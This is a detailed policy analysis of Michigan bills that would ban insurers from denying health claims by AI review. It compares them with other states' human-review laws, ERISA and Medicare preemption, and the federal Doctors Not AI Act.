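Under Illinois law, only a "clinical peer" can make an adverse determination based on medical necessity, and an insurer can't rely solely on an "algorithmic automated process," according to KFF. A clinical peer is, roughly, a clinician qualified in the same field as the one who ordered the care. Only a clinical peer can review an appeal, too. But software can still score a doctor's request for a back MRI, summarize the patient's records and recommend a refusal, and a peer who accepts that recommendation after a few seconds has formally made the decision.

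Arizona's House Bill 2175 targets token reviews more directly. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a health care provider must independently review a claim or prior authorization request before the insurer denies it, and the insurer can't base the denial solely on any other source. "Any other source" could be a predictive model, a fixed rule or a contractor's advice, so Arizona doesn't need to define AI. The law also covers claims for payment, so it is more relevant than most such laws to bulk denials like those Cigna allegedly made using its PxDx system.

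Utah's Senate Bill 319 uses similar language for prior authorization. A person who refuses a request on medical grounds must exercise independent medical judgment and can't rely solely on "recommendations from any other source," according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). But it is hard to prove that someone's judgment wasn't independent. If a doctor agrees with the software in 98 of 100 cases, the doctor may be deferring to it, or the software may be right in those cases.

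Washington's Senate Bill 5395 gives an examiner more to check, because the reviewer must consider the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An insurer's computer logs might show whether the reviewer opened those records, and for how long. The law covers prior authorization. If a similar list applied to claims, a reviewer could not consider everything on it in the 1.2 seconds that PxDx reviews reportedly averaged.

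Georgia requires less, because a clinical peer only has to "participate" in a qualified person's review before AI can issue an adverse determination, which may mean less than making the decision. The AI can't supersede the peer's judgment, but Georgia expressly allows insurers to use AI, including in making decisions. Iowa lets AI do the initial review of a prior authorization request but doesn't let an insurer use it as the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request on medical grounds.

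Most of these laws concern medical necessity, so they leave out many billing disputes. Illinois has passed a separate law on downcoding. From January 2028, it will let software flag a claim but require a person to make or review every decision to downcode it, Becker's Payer Issues reports. Indiana also restricted automated downcoding, starting in July 2026. Another Indiana law, as Manatt Health describes it, bars providers from submitting claims with AI unless a provider or another person involved in preparing the claim has reviewed it.

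The Michigan bills cover downcoding only through the word "modify." They restrict the practice more than Illinois does because, read literally, they would prohibit an AI-assisted reduction even if a person reviewed it.

### Weighing the patient's circumstances

Some states regulate what the software considers as well as who makes the decision. California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It bars insurers from using AI or similar tools as the sole means to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, whether before, during or after treatment. The tools must also base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's medical history and circumstances, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department.

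California's law uses the same three verbs as Michigan's bills. There is no direct evidence that Michigan's drafters started from California's law, but if they did, they dropped the word "sole," replaced care with claims and left out the rest. The similarity is another reason to think the drafters may have had treatment requests in mind.

Alabama's Senate Bill 63, in force since October 1, 2026, has a comparable rule for prior authorization. Insurers that use AI must make sure its decisions are based on the patient's clinical history and circumstances. A model that assessed the MRI request using only the patient's age and diagnosis code would fail this test. It would be much more likely to pass if it also considered the severity of the pain and the six weeks of physical therapy.

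The requirement doesn't specify how much weight those facts must get. Washington and Colorado add that AI can't rely only on data about groups of patients. All predictive models, including nH Predict, learn from data about groups. An insurer could comply by feeding the patient's own details into such a model, even if those details barely changed the result. Doctors would need to test whether the model responds properly to facts that should matter, for example by adding a symptom to a patient's file and checking whether the recommendation changes.

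California and Washington also require insurers to apply AI fairly, which addresses errors that even a careful reviewer might miss. KFF cites a study of algorithms that used patients' health care costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. The algorithms greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, whose costs are often lower because they have less access to care. That evidence doesn't come from insurers' denials, but a similar flaw in an insurer's software would show up only when someone compared results across many patients.

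### Telling patients and regulators

Utah's disclosure rules start on January 1, 2027. Insurers will have to tell the state's insurance department if they use AI to review authorization requests, and describe that use on their websites in plain language. Becker's Payer Issues reports that insurers will also have to disclose their use of AI to providers and patients, and publish their approval and denial statistics.

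It is unclear from the published summaries whether a Utah patient will get this information with a denial or as a general statement. A sentence on an insurer's website saying that it uses AI would not help a patient work out why the insurer refused an MRI, or whether software had missed the physical therapy records. Michigan's insurance regulator made a similarly general request in its 2024 bulletin, but insurers don't have to follow it.

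Nebraska requires insurers to disclose their use of AI to providers and patients and on their websites. Georgia and Iowa don't require disclosure specific to AI, but Iowa makes the reviewing organization certify the reviewer's qualifications to the requesting doctor. In Washington, the patient and the doctor learn the credentials and specialty of the clinician who oversaw a denial. These details may help an appeal more than knowing that the insurer used AI. For example, a doctor could object that the person who refused a spinal MRI had no experience of spinal problems.

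Some states require insurers to report their use of AI to the regulator. Maryland insurers that use AI in adverse decisions must report that use every quarter, according to Insurify. Washington insurers must report each year what percentage of their prior authorization denials AI "aided."

That percentage will depend on what counts as aid. Suppose a model scores 1,000 requests, approves 700 and sends 300 to clinicians, who deny 60. The insurer could report that AI aided all 60 denials, because the model determined which requests the clinicians saw, or none of them, because the clinicians never saw the scores. Unless Washington's insurance commissioner specifies what counts, one insurer could report 100 percent while another with an identical system reports zero.

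Texas gives its regulator more direct access. Under Senate Bill 815, the insurance commissioner can inspect an insurer's use of an automated decision system for utilization review at any time, KFF reports. The American Medical Association (2025) says the bill clarifies the commissioner's authority. An examiner could therefore check a setting like EviCore's approval threshold without waiting for a patient to complain.

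Texas's law is also the closest of the enacted laws to the Michigan ban. The Kansas Legislative Research Department summarizes it as prohibiting the use of AI to make adverse determinations about medical necessity, but allowing it for administrative support and fraud detection. A Texas doctor could probably read an AI summary of a patient's chart before refusing care, since the doctor would make the determination. Read literally, the Michigan bills would make the same refusal illegal. They also have no exception for fraud detection, one of insurers' main uses of AI.

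### Louisiana's withdrawn bill

A 2026 Louisiana bill combined most of these approaches and also addressed the problem of proof. According to the digest of the Louisiana Legislature's *SB 246* (2026), an insurer would have had to tell patients if it used AI or an automated decision system in reaching a decision. Patients who appealed could have obtained copies of all documents relevant to that software, and the insurer could not have used AI in the new review.

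An amendment in the Louisiana Legislature required the signature of "a licensed physician who personally reviewed the medical record" and was responsible for the clinical judgment. This goes further than Michigan's current rule for prior authorization, which doesn't expressly require the physician to read the record before a first denial. A physician who signed without reading the record would be making a false statement about a specific patient.

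Another amendment would have invalidated any denial to which AI had materially contributed unless the insurer could show that it had reached the decision independently. If software recommended refusing the MRI and a doctor agreed, the insurer would have had to prove that the doctor had not deferred to the software, perhaps with notes the doctor wrote before seeing the recommendation. Under the Michigan bills, whoever alleges a breach would normally have to prove it, usually without access to the insurer's records.

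The bill also gave the state's insurance commissioner power to order an independent review of the software at the insurer's expense. A further amendment from the Louisiana Legislature would have required insurers to disclose the software's data sources, training parameters and validation methods on request.

The Louisiana bill did not become law. The state Senate withdrew it on May 28, 2026, the National Law Review reports. It is unclear whether legislators objected to the burden of proof, the cost or something else. Bills on insurers' use of AI also failed in New Hampshire and stalled in Pennsylvania that year.

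### How Minnesota's ban became a review requirement

Minnesota legislators considered two versions of a bill much closer to Michigan's. The original text of House File 2500 would have stopped insurers from using an algorithm or AI program to approve or deny a prior authorization request. An amended House version no longer covered approvals and would have barred insurers from "using an algorithm or artificial intelligence when making an adverse determination." This version applied to prior authorization rather than claims, and the word "algorithm" would have included software that follows fixed rules. Otherwise it was about as short and strict as the Michigan sentence.

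The second proposal, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1856* (2026), was stricter and would have banned AI from every part of utilization review, including appeals. It used a federal statute's definition of AI. The physician who denied a request would have had to attest in writing that nobody had used AI in the review, and a denial that broke the rule would have been void. The state attorney general could have enforced the ban.

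Under the Michigan bills, an insurer could break the ban, pay a fine and leave the denial in place. Minnesota's rule would have voided the denial itself, although the insurer might then have reviewed the request again without AI and reached the same answer.

Neither ban became law in that form. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA Priority AI Utilization Review Language Heads to Conference Committee* (2026) explains that the Senate put a version of the second proposal into a large commerce bill, while the House's version of the bill had no such language. By then, the association said, the proposal allowed insurers to use AI to process claims and approve care. Negotiators from the two chambers agreed on a final text, and both chambers passed it in mid-May.

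Minnesota's provision, which takes effect in January 2027, forbids a reviewing organization to use "any form of automated processing alone without a clinician review" when it makes an adverse determination. The broad phrase "automated processing" avoids arguments over whether a fixed rule is AI. But state law already required a physician to make adverse determinations on clinical grounds, according to the text published by the Minnesota Legislature. For those decisions, the new provision may do little more than confirm that the requirement still applies when an insurer uses software.

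In Minnesota's statute, "alone" describes the automated processing, so a doctor can still read the software's recommendation, agree with it and deny the request. Supporters described the legislation as stronger than that. The Minnesota Medical Association said in *Legislative Session Ends with Positive Outcomes for MMA Priorities* (2026) that it prohibits the use of AI in adverse decisions, and that a qualified provider "alone must make the call." A statement on the Minnesota House website (2026), quoting the sponsor of HF 2500, Rep. Alex Falconer, also called it a ban on using AI to deny prior authorization.

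If Michigan's bills return in 2027, they could easily change in the same way. Legislators could add one word that turns the AI ban into a rule about human review, and still publicly call it a ban.

### The laws and bills compared

A dash in the table means the published summaries of an enacted law don't describe that feature. The law may still contain it, and penalties often come from a state's general insurance code.

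| Law or bill | Decisions covered | Definition of AI | Human role | Notice of AI use | Audit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4536 and HB 4537 (not passed) | "Claims," probably bills for past care | None | None | None | None | General fines for insurers; possibly a misdemeanor for Medicaid plans |
| Minnesota HF 4188 (enacted) | Adverse determinations | None; covers "any form of automated processing" | A clinician must review | None | None | None specific to this rule |
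| Minnesota SF 1856 (not passed in this form) | All utilization review, including appeals | Federal definition | A physician decides and attests that nobody used AI | None | None | Denial is void; attorney general can enforce |
| Louisiana SB 246 (withdrawn) | Utilization review and coverage decisions | Defines AI and automated decision systems | A physician reads the record and signs | To patient and regulator | Regulator can inspect; insurer pays for independent review | Denial is invalid unless the insurer shows independent judgment |
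| Arizona HB 2175 (enacted) | Claims and prior authorization | Not specific to AI | A clinician reviews independently | — | — | — |
| Illinois utilization review law | Medical necessity | Refers to an "algorithmic automated process" | A clinical peer decides | — | — | — |
| California SB 1120 (enacted) | Medical necessity, before, during or after treatment | — | A physician or other competent clinician decides | — | State agencies can inspect; periodic checks of accuracy | — |
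| Alabama SB 63 (enacted) | Prior authorization | — | AI can't decide alone | Insurer must disclose use | — | — |
| Utah SB 319 (enacted) | Prior authorization | — | Reviewer uses independent medical judgment | To the state, providers and patients, and online | — | — |
| Texas SB 815 (enacted) | Medical necessity | Refers to an "automated decision system" | AI can't make the denial | — | Regulator can inspect at any time | — |

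### Have the laws changed anything?

Many of these laws are too new to have had much effect. Washington's took effect in June 2026, Iowa's in July and Alabama's in October. The laws in Colorado, Georgia, Minnesota and Utah take effect in January 2027. California's has been in effect for nearly two years, but a change in the number of denials there would be hard to interpret because many insurers promised in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials in prior authorization. A drop in denials since then could come from the law, the promise or something else.

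Nearly all the laws depend on reviewers noticing when software is wrong. Suppose software recommends 1,000 denials, of which 100 are mistakes. If reviewers catch 80 of the mistakes, 20 patients are wrongly denied coverage, compared with 90 if they catch 10. In both cases, every denial could satisfy a rule like Illinois's, because a qualified person made each decision.

EviCore's reported pace of work and the alleged pressure on naviHealth's employees to follow nH Predict's projections give some reason to doubt that reviewers catch the software's errors, since both would make reviewers more likely to defer to it. Neither account shows how many errors reviewers missed.

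A regulator could measure how much reviewers defer to the software by giving two groups of an insurer's reviewers old denials that an external review had overturned, with the outcomes removed. Only one group would see the software's original recommendations. If that group upheld many more of the denials, deference to the software would be the likely explanation. A regulator might get the necessary files through Texas's inspection power or the independent reviews in Louisiana's bill.

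Requiring a clinician to make every refusal did not prevent complaints about Medicare's WISeR trial, which uses AI. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported that doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape. Their accounts don't establish how often errors occur or whether AI causes them. The trial also introduced prior authorization for services that rarely needed it before, which would have caused some delay with any technology.

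Attempts to get details of the AI tools used in the WISeR trial have led to litigation, according to KFF. So a state that wants to evaluate its own law would do better to write access to the data into the statute.

Disclosure could help patients if it led more of them to appeal. If a notice about AI raised the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage from 11.7 percent to 20 percent, 83 more patients in every 1,000 denied care would appeal, and about 68 of them would win at the 2023 success rate. The real gain would probably be smaller, because patients with strong cases are already more likely to appeal.

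How well a rule protects patients would also depend on what the notice says. If every denial letter carried the same sentence about AI, patients might soon ignore it. If the letter listed the facts the software had extracted from the chart, the patient could check them. The back pain patient could see that the list left out the physical therapy and send the missing record.

Regulators can sometimes challenge automated denials under laws that aren't about AI. KFF reports that the US Department of Labor used general federal rules for employers' health plans in a case over automated bulk denials, and that the settlement created a fund to compensate patients. The case is apparently the department's suit against UMR. Such a fund would probably help a patient more than the capped fines available under Michigan's bill for private insurers.

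Insurers are getting advice to prepare for questions about compliance. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), written for people who work at health plans, includes the question of whether they could show regulators how a human reviewer shaped each adverse determination involving an algorithm. Such records would be valuable even in states without disclosure laws, because examiners could use them to tell whether a reviewer had actually evaluated the claim or only signed the decision.

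### Insurers' objections and the replies

Insurers argue that they use AI mainly to approve care faster and that clinicians already decide denials. Dan Endreson of the Minnesota Council of Health Plans, which represents nonprofit insurers, made this case at a February 2026 hearing on HF 2500. He said insurers were using the technology "to get us to a 'yes' as fast as possible," according to the Minnesota House's *Panel hears bill to ban AI denials of health insurance prior authorizations*. He welcomed the amendment that limited the ban to denials.

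That amendment addressed the strongest complaint about speed by allowing automatic approvals. The original bill would have forbidden them, so patients with routine requests would have had to wait for a person. A ban limited to denials can still slow approvals if an insurer drops its software to avoid legal risk, but insurers have much less reason to drop it under a rule that only requires human review of denials.

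Doctors replied that a reviewer in the same or a similar specialty should make any adverse determination. The Minnesota Medical Association later supported this position with national survey figures, in a letter included in the same packet as comments from the Minnesota Department of Commerce (2026). In the survey, 94 percent of physicians said prior authorization delays necessary care, and nearly one in four said it had contributed to a serious harm such as hospitalization or death. These figures cover prior authorization as a whole, so they support requiring it less often more than they support restricting the software.

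Insurers and doctors disagreed less than the debate suggested. Insurers said that clinicians already made the denials, and doctors wanted the law to require this. Minnesota's final wording suited both, another sign that it may not change much in practice. Jason Adkins, who heads a Catholic advocacy group in the state, supported the provision on moral grounds, writing in the same packet that "healthcare by algorithm is wrong." He also praised it for allowing useful AI and covering only denials that no clinician had reviewed.

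Even a law that repeats current practice can be worth having, because insurers can abandon a voluntary practice. Some chose not to sign an updated version of their national pledge on prior authorization less than a year after making the original one, according to Sausser and Rayasam (2026), in *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process*. Those insurers may still use clinicians to review denials, but patients can't count on them to continue.

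Another objection is that rules differ from state to state, which is also an argument for federal efforts to override state laws. Iowa requires a company to certify its reviewers' qualifications to doctors, Utah requires it to publish its use of AI, and Washington requires it to count AI-aided denials. A company operating in all three states needs separate letters, reports or software changes for each duty. This would probably be harder on smaller insurers, which have fewer members to spread the cost across.

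The core requirement varies much less. Digital Health Insights argues that Republican-led and Democratic-led states have settled on similar principles, above all that AI should not decide on its own who gets care. An insurer could meet most of the human review rules by having a suitably qualified clinician read the patient's record and make every medical denial. It would then mainly have to adjust its notices and reports for each state.

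The Michigan ban would be harder to fit into that system. Iowa lets insurers use AI for the initial review of a request, and Georgia expressly allows it to take part in decisions. Read literally, the Michigan bills would bar an insurer from denying a claim that had been through the same kind of AI review, even if a specialist then spent an hour on the file. An insurer working in all three states would need a separate process for Michigan, and the bills give regulators no means to find out whether that process would produce better decisions.

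## Whose coverage could a Michigan law reach, and could federal law override it?

An insurer would need a separate process for Michigan only for members whose coverage the state can regulate, probably fewer than half of its residents. For example, two neighbors might both carry Blue Cross cards. One works for a small shop that buys insurance from Blue Cross. The other works for a large manufacturer that pays its employees' medical bills itself and hires Blue Cross to process them. The same software may review both neighbors' MRI claims, but Michigan's ban would probably protect only the first neighbor.

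### Plans that insurers sell

HB 4536 applies to any insurer that delivers or renews a health insurance policy in Michigan. That plainly includes policies people buy for themselves. The bill doesn't name health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which generally cover care only from their own network, but it applies to them too. Under the Michigan Legislature's *"Health maintenance organization" and "insurer" defined* (1956), "insurer" in the Insurance Code normally includes an HMO. Another section applies the code's rules for health insurers to HMOs, with a short list of exceptions. The list doesn't include chapter 34, where HB 4536 would go.

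It is less clear whether the ban covers policies sold to employers. Most of chapter 34 applies to group contracts "only as provided in this chapter," according to the Michigan Legislature, and HB 4536 doesn't contain the word "group." Michigan's 2022 prior authorization law does name group policies. So an insurer could argue that the ban covers only individual policies.

That argument would probably fail. The code's definition of a health insurance policy includes a "certificate," the usual name for the document an employee gets under an employer's group policy. The Legislature added that definition in the same 2016 act that last amended the chapter's rule on group contracts, so it probably meant the two to work together. Sponsors of a new bill could settle the question by writing "individual or group."

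Whether the ban applies also depends on where the insurer issues the policy, which may not be where the patient lives. If a Michigan resident works for an Ohio company, the insurer may have issued the group policy in Ohio. The resident could then have to argue that the insurer delivered a certificate in Michigan.

HB 4537 raises fewer of these questions because it would apply to Medicaid enrollees whether the state or a private plan handles the claim. Michigan also has more control over Medicaid than over private employers' plans because it runs the program and writes the contracts. However, KFF notes that the federal government must approve those contracts.

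### Why self-insured plans are out of reach

Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) in 1974 partly so that an employer with workers in many states could run one benefit plan under one set of rules. Three of its clauses determine what Michigan can do.

The first clause displaces, or "preempts," state laws that "relate to" private employers' benefit plans. A rule about how a plan reviews its members' claims relates to the plan, so this clause alone would prevent Michigan's ban from applying to either neighbor's coverage.

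The second clause makes an exception for state laws that regulate insurance, so Michigan can regulate Blue Cross when it sells a policy to the small shop. The third clause limits that exception by forbidding states to treat an employer's plan as an insurer. The manufacturer takes on the cost of its workers' care much as an insurer would, but Michigan can't regulate its plan as insurance. In *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a Pennsylvania law could apply to insurers that sold policies to employers, but not to an employer's self-insured plan.

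HB 4536 would still have to qualify as a law that regulates insurance. Under the Court's test in *Kentucky Association of Health Plans v. Miller* (2003), a law must be directed at insurers and must substantially affect how they and their customers share risk. The bill is clearly directed at insurers, but an insurer could argue that it doesn't affect risk sharing because it restricts reviewers' tools and leaves the policy's benefits unchanged.

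The closest precedent favors Michigan. In *Rush Prudential HMO v. Moran* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Illinois law that gave HMO patients an independent medical review. Like the Michigan bills, that law concerned how an insurer settles a dispute over care. However, it required the HMO to cover whatever the reviewer found necessary, so it affected what patients received more directly than a ban on AI would.

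HB 4536 bars an insurer that issues policies in Michigan from using an AI review to deny "a claim," but it doesn't say that the claim must arise under one of those policies. Read literally, the ban would apply to Blue Cross even when it processes claims for the manufacturer's self-insured plan. ERISA would probably prevent this, since KFF concludes that the federal law would likely preempt state AI laws on claims review in self-insured plans. The limits of preemption are still in dispute, and courts are now deciding whether state laws on pharmacy benefits can apply to such plans.

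ERISA doesn't govern the plans that state and local governments provide for their employees. Michigan could therefore extend the ban to self-funded plans for teachers or police officers, as it did with its prior authorization law, but HB 4536 doesn't mention those plans.

### What protects employees instead

ERISA entitles people in private employers' plans to a "full and fair" review of their claims. Federal regulators have not yet explained what this means when the plan uses AI, according to KFF. Employers must also act in their enrollees' interest and monitor the companies they hire. These duties have been of little practical use to patients, because enrollees' lawsuits accusing employers of breaching them in their health plans have so far failed.

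The second neighbor does have the right to an external review. The Affordable Care Act extended that right to everyone with private coverage, including people in self-insured plans. The Department of Labor can also act against a company that processes claims, as it did against UMR over bulk denials.

ERISA would also limit what Michigan could add to the bill. In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), the Supreme Court held that patients in employers' plans couldn't use a Texas law to sue over refusals of coverage, because ERISA's own remedies were exclusive. If a new version of HB 4536 let patients sue insurers for denying care based on an AI review, the small shop's employee probably couldn't use that right either. Such a right would mainly help people who buy their own insurance.

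### Medicare and federal employees

Michigan licenses the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans. But under the Medicare statute, federal standards for these plans override state law, except for laws on licensing and solvency. This exception is much narrower than ERISA's, which preserves state insurance regulation in general. A ban on AI in claims review concerns neither licensing nor solvency, so it would almost certainly not apply to Medicare Advantage plans.

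Federal law does not override every state-law claim. In the nH Predict case, for example, the plaintiffs can still pursue a contract claim that UnitedHealth broke its own promise. A Michigan ban, however, would impose a new standard on the plan, which the Medicare statute prevents.

Medicare Advantage members already have protections that the Michigan bills lack. KFF explains that under 2023 regulations and 2024 guidance, a plan can't decide medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. A health care professional must also review any denial based on medical necessity. If a model predicts from similar patients that someone will need 17 days of rehabilitation, the plan must consider whether that person can manage at home before it stops paying on day 17.

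The rules let the plan use the projection as one input, so a reviewer could still defer to it. They also don't address every risk of the software. In 2024 the Biden administration proposed further rules on bias and discrimination in Medicare Advantage plans' use of AI, but the Trump administration did not finalize them.

Michigan has no power over traditional Medicare, because the federal government decides what it covers. Medicare could extend its WISeR trial of AI in prior authorization to the state. Congressman Greg Landsman's office announced a resolution to end the trial under a law that lets Congress overturn agency rules (*Landsman, DelBene Lead Fight to Overturn AI Model*). The Senate left AI prior authorization in place in Medicare in July 2026, according to Medical Economics' *Doctors cheer payment bill as Senate keeps AI prior auths in Medicare* (2026).

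Federal employees usually have private insurance too, but through contracts between insurers and the federal government. Under the statute governing this program, the contracts' terms on coverage and benefits override state insurance law. HB 4536 would probably not protect a postal worker in Detroit, even if the worker's insurer also sold policies to Michigan businesses.

### A rough count

The number of people the bills would reach depends mainly on how many employees have fully insured plans. KFF says most workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans, so the fully insured share is below half, and the estimate below assumes 35 percent. It also assumes Michigan has 10 million residents, including 5 million with coverage through an employer and 500,000 who buy their own. These are round numbers chosen to show the scale, not enrollment counts. The Medicaid figure rounds up the "nearly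 2 million" people whom the state's Medicaid plans served in 2024.

| Coverage | Residents in this estimate | Bill that would reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Policies people buy for themselves | 0.5 million | HB 4536 |
| Fully insured employers' plans | 1.75 million | HB 4536, probably |
| Medicaid plans | 2 million | HB 4537 |
| Self-insured employers' plans, and federal employees' plans | 3.25 million | Neither |
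| Medicare, military coverage and no insurance | 2.5 million | Neither |

On these assumptions, HB 4536 would reach 2.25 million people, or between a fifth and a quarter of residents. HB 4537 would reach another fifth. Together they would reach 4.25 million people, a little over 40 percent of residents.

The total would fall to 3.75 million if only 25 percent of people with employer coverage were in fully insured plans, and rise to 4.75 million if 45 percent were. A court ruling that HB 4536 covers only individual policies, not group ones, would change the total more than either of these. That bill would then reach about 500,000 people, and both bills together would reach a quarter of the state.

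The estimate has other weaknesses. Some people have two kinds of coverage, such as Medicare and Medicaid, and HB 4537 could protect them when Medicaid handles a claim. The estimate also applies KFF's statement about workers nationwide to Michigan workers and their families.

### The federal push against state AI laws

The Trump administration wants to limit state regulation of AI, which could affect even the coverage that Michigan now regulates. In 2025, congressional Republicans tried and failed to add a ten-year ban on such regulation to a budget law. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended withholding AI-related federal funding from states with "burdensome AI regulations."

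In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Department of Justice task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order isn't specific to health care, but the National Health Law Program, a legal advocacy group, argues in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* that the order directly targets state laws on automated decisions about care. The group also warns that states may weaken their rules for fear of a lawsuit.

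The order can't cancel a state statute by itself. Under the U.S. Constitution, federal statutes, treaties and the Constitution itself override conflicting state laws. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can displace state law only if the president is using a power granted by the Constitution or Congress, and Congress had refused to ban state regulation of AI. The task force would therefore have to sue Michigan and persuade a judge that the ban conflicts with an existing federal statute or with the Constitution.

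The argument that a patchwork of state AI rules burdens interstate commerce would be weak against HB 4536. Congress left the regulation of insurance mainly to the states in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, and the Supreme Court has long read that act as removing most such objections to state insurance laws.

A lawsuit, or the threat of one, can still lead a state to change its law. The order cited Colorado's broad AI law, SB 205, as an example of an onerous law. Colorado rewrote it in May 2026, shortly after two constitutional challenges, according to Manatt Health. The order can't be the only reason for the rewrite, since Governor Jared Polis had asked for revisions when he signed the original law. States have also kept legislating on health insurance, with at least nine passing laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, after Trump had signed the order.

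### Would Michigan's ban survive a federal AI law?

An act of Congress would be a greater threat than the executive order. In its 2026 National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, the administration recommended that Congress preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws. The framework contains few details and nothing specific to health insurance, according to KFF. As of May 2026, Congress was still considering AI legislation.

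The administration also proposed exceptions that would let states keep enforcing general laws against companies that develop or use AI, including laws to prevent fraud and protect consumers. Michigan could argue that HB 4536 protects consumers and regulates insurance, which states have traditionally done. The bill restricts insurers that use AI, so it also avoids the framework's separate objection to punishing developers for what others do with their models.

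HB 4536 may not count as "general" under the exception, because it forbids denials specifically because the review used AI. A law that required a doctor to read the patient's record before any denial, whatever software the insurer used, would fit the exception much better. Arizona's law takes roughly that approach, and Michigan's existing physician rule for prior authorization doesn't mention AI either. If Michigan legislators expect Congress to act, they have a good reason to regulate how claims are reviewed rather than the use of AI.

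The McCarran-Ferguson Act might protect HB 4536 even without an exception. Under that act, a federal statute normally doesn't override a state insurance law unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. A federal AI law that didn't mention insurance might therefore leave the ban in place, but Congress could override the ban by naming insurance in the new law.

Michigan would need a different defense for HB 4537, because the bill regulates a public program. The state could argue that it was only telling its own agency and contractors how to handle claims. KFF treats whether state consumer protections in this area would survive as an open question, and that would depend on the wording of the federal law.

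### The Doctors Not AI Act

Only Congress can set the same rule for both neighbors, and the Doctors Not AI Act, H.R. 10210, would do that. Rep. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, introduced it on September 1, 2026, with Michigan's Tom Barrett and two other members.

According to FastDemocracy's *HR 10210* (2026), the federal bill's official title names "group health plans" as well as insurers that sell group or individual coverage. The bill would amend ERISA, the Public Health Service Act and the federal tax code. Congress often amends all three together when it sets rules for private health coverage, because each covers different plans or provides a different means of enforcement. The ERISA amendment matters most here because it would extend the bill to private employers' self-insured plans. By the rough numbers above, the bill could reach up to 5.5 million Michigan residents, compared with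 2.25 million for HB 4536.

The act would let insurers use AI to help process claims, but the licensed professional who denied care as not medically necessary would have to review the patient's circumstances independently, according to the Office of Congressman Greg Landsman's *Landsman Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Keep AI from Making Health Care Decisions* (2026). A doctor could therefore read an AI summary of the MRI request and lawfully deny it, which the Michigan ban might not allow.

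Insurers would also have to put AI-generated outputs in the administrative record (Office of Congressman Tom Barrett, *Barrett Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Protect Patients From AI Insurance Denials*, 2026). This record is the file behind a decision. When an employee sues over a denial, the judge often looks only at that file and may defer to the plan's judgment. With the software's summary in the file, the patient could show the judge that the summary left out, for example, six weeks of physical therapy.

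Skeete adds, in a summary written with AI (*Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*), that reviewers could not presume the software's output was valid. A denial notice would have to disclose the insurer's use of AI, the AI's role and the reviewer's credentials. The Michigan bills include none of these duties.

Federal law already forbids many plans from limiting mental health care more strictly than other medical care. According to Skeete's summary, a separate provision of the act would count AI review as a limit under that rule. A plan that used AI to question most requests for psychotherapy, but few comparable requests for physical therapy, might then have to justify the difference.

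The title doesn't mention Medicare, Medicaid or the federal employees' program. Another bipartisan bill, H.R. 9734, covers Medicare Advantage. Reps. Greg Murphy, a Republican, and Herb Conaway, a Democrat, both physicians, introduced it in July 2026. From the 2027 plan year, it would require a qualified physician to approve each AI-assisted denial and attest that they used independent judgment, according to LeadingAge's *New Bill Aims to Rein in AI-Driven MA Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). It would also let the federal health department audit how plans use AI in prior authorization.

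Michigan could probably keep a stricter rule for insurers if the Doctors Not AI Act passed. The Public Health Service Act generally preserves state insurance standards unless they prevent a federal requirement from applying. An insurer could obey both laws by having a doctor review the first neighbor's claim without AI, though the doctor could still use AI on the second neighbor's claim.

The House sent the act to three committees the day it was introduced, and it was still in committee on October 8, 2026. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
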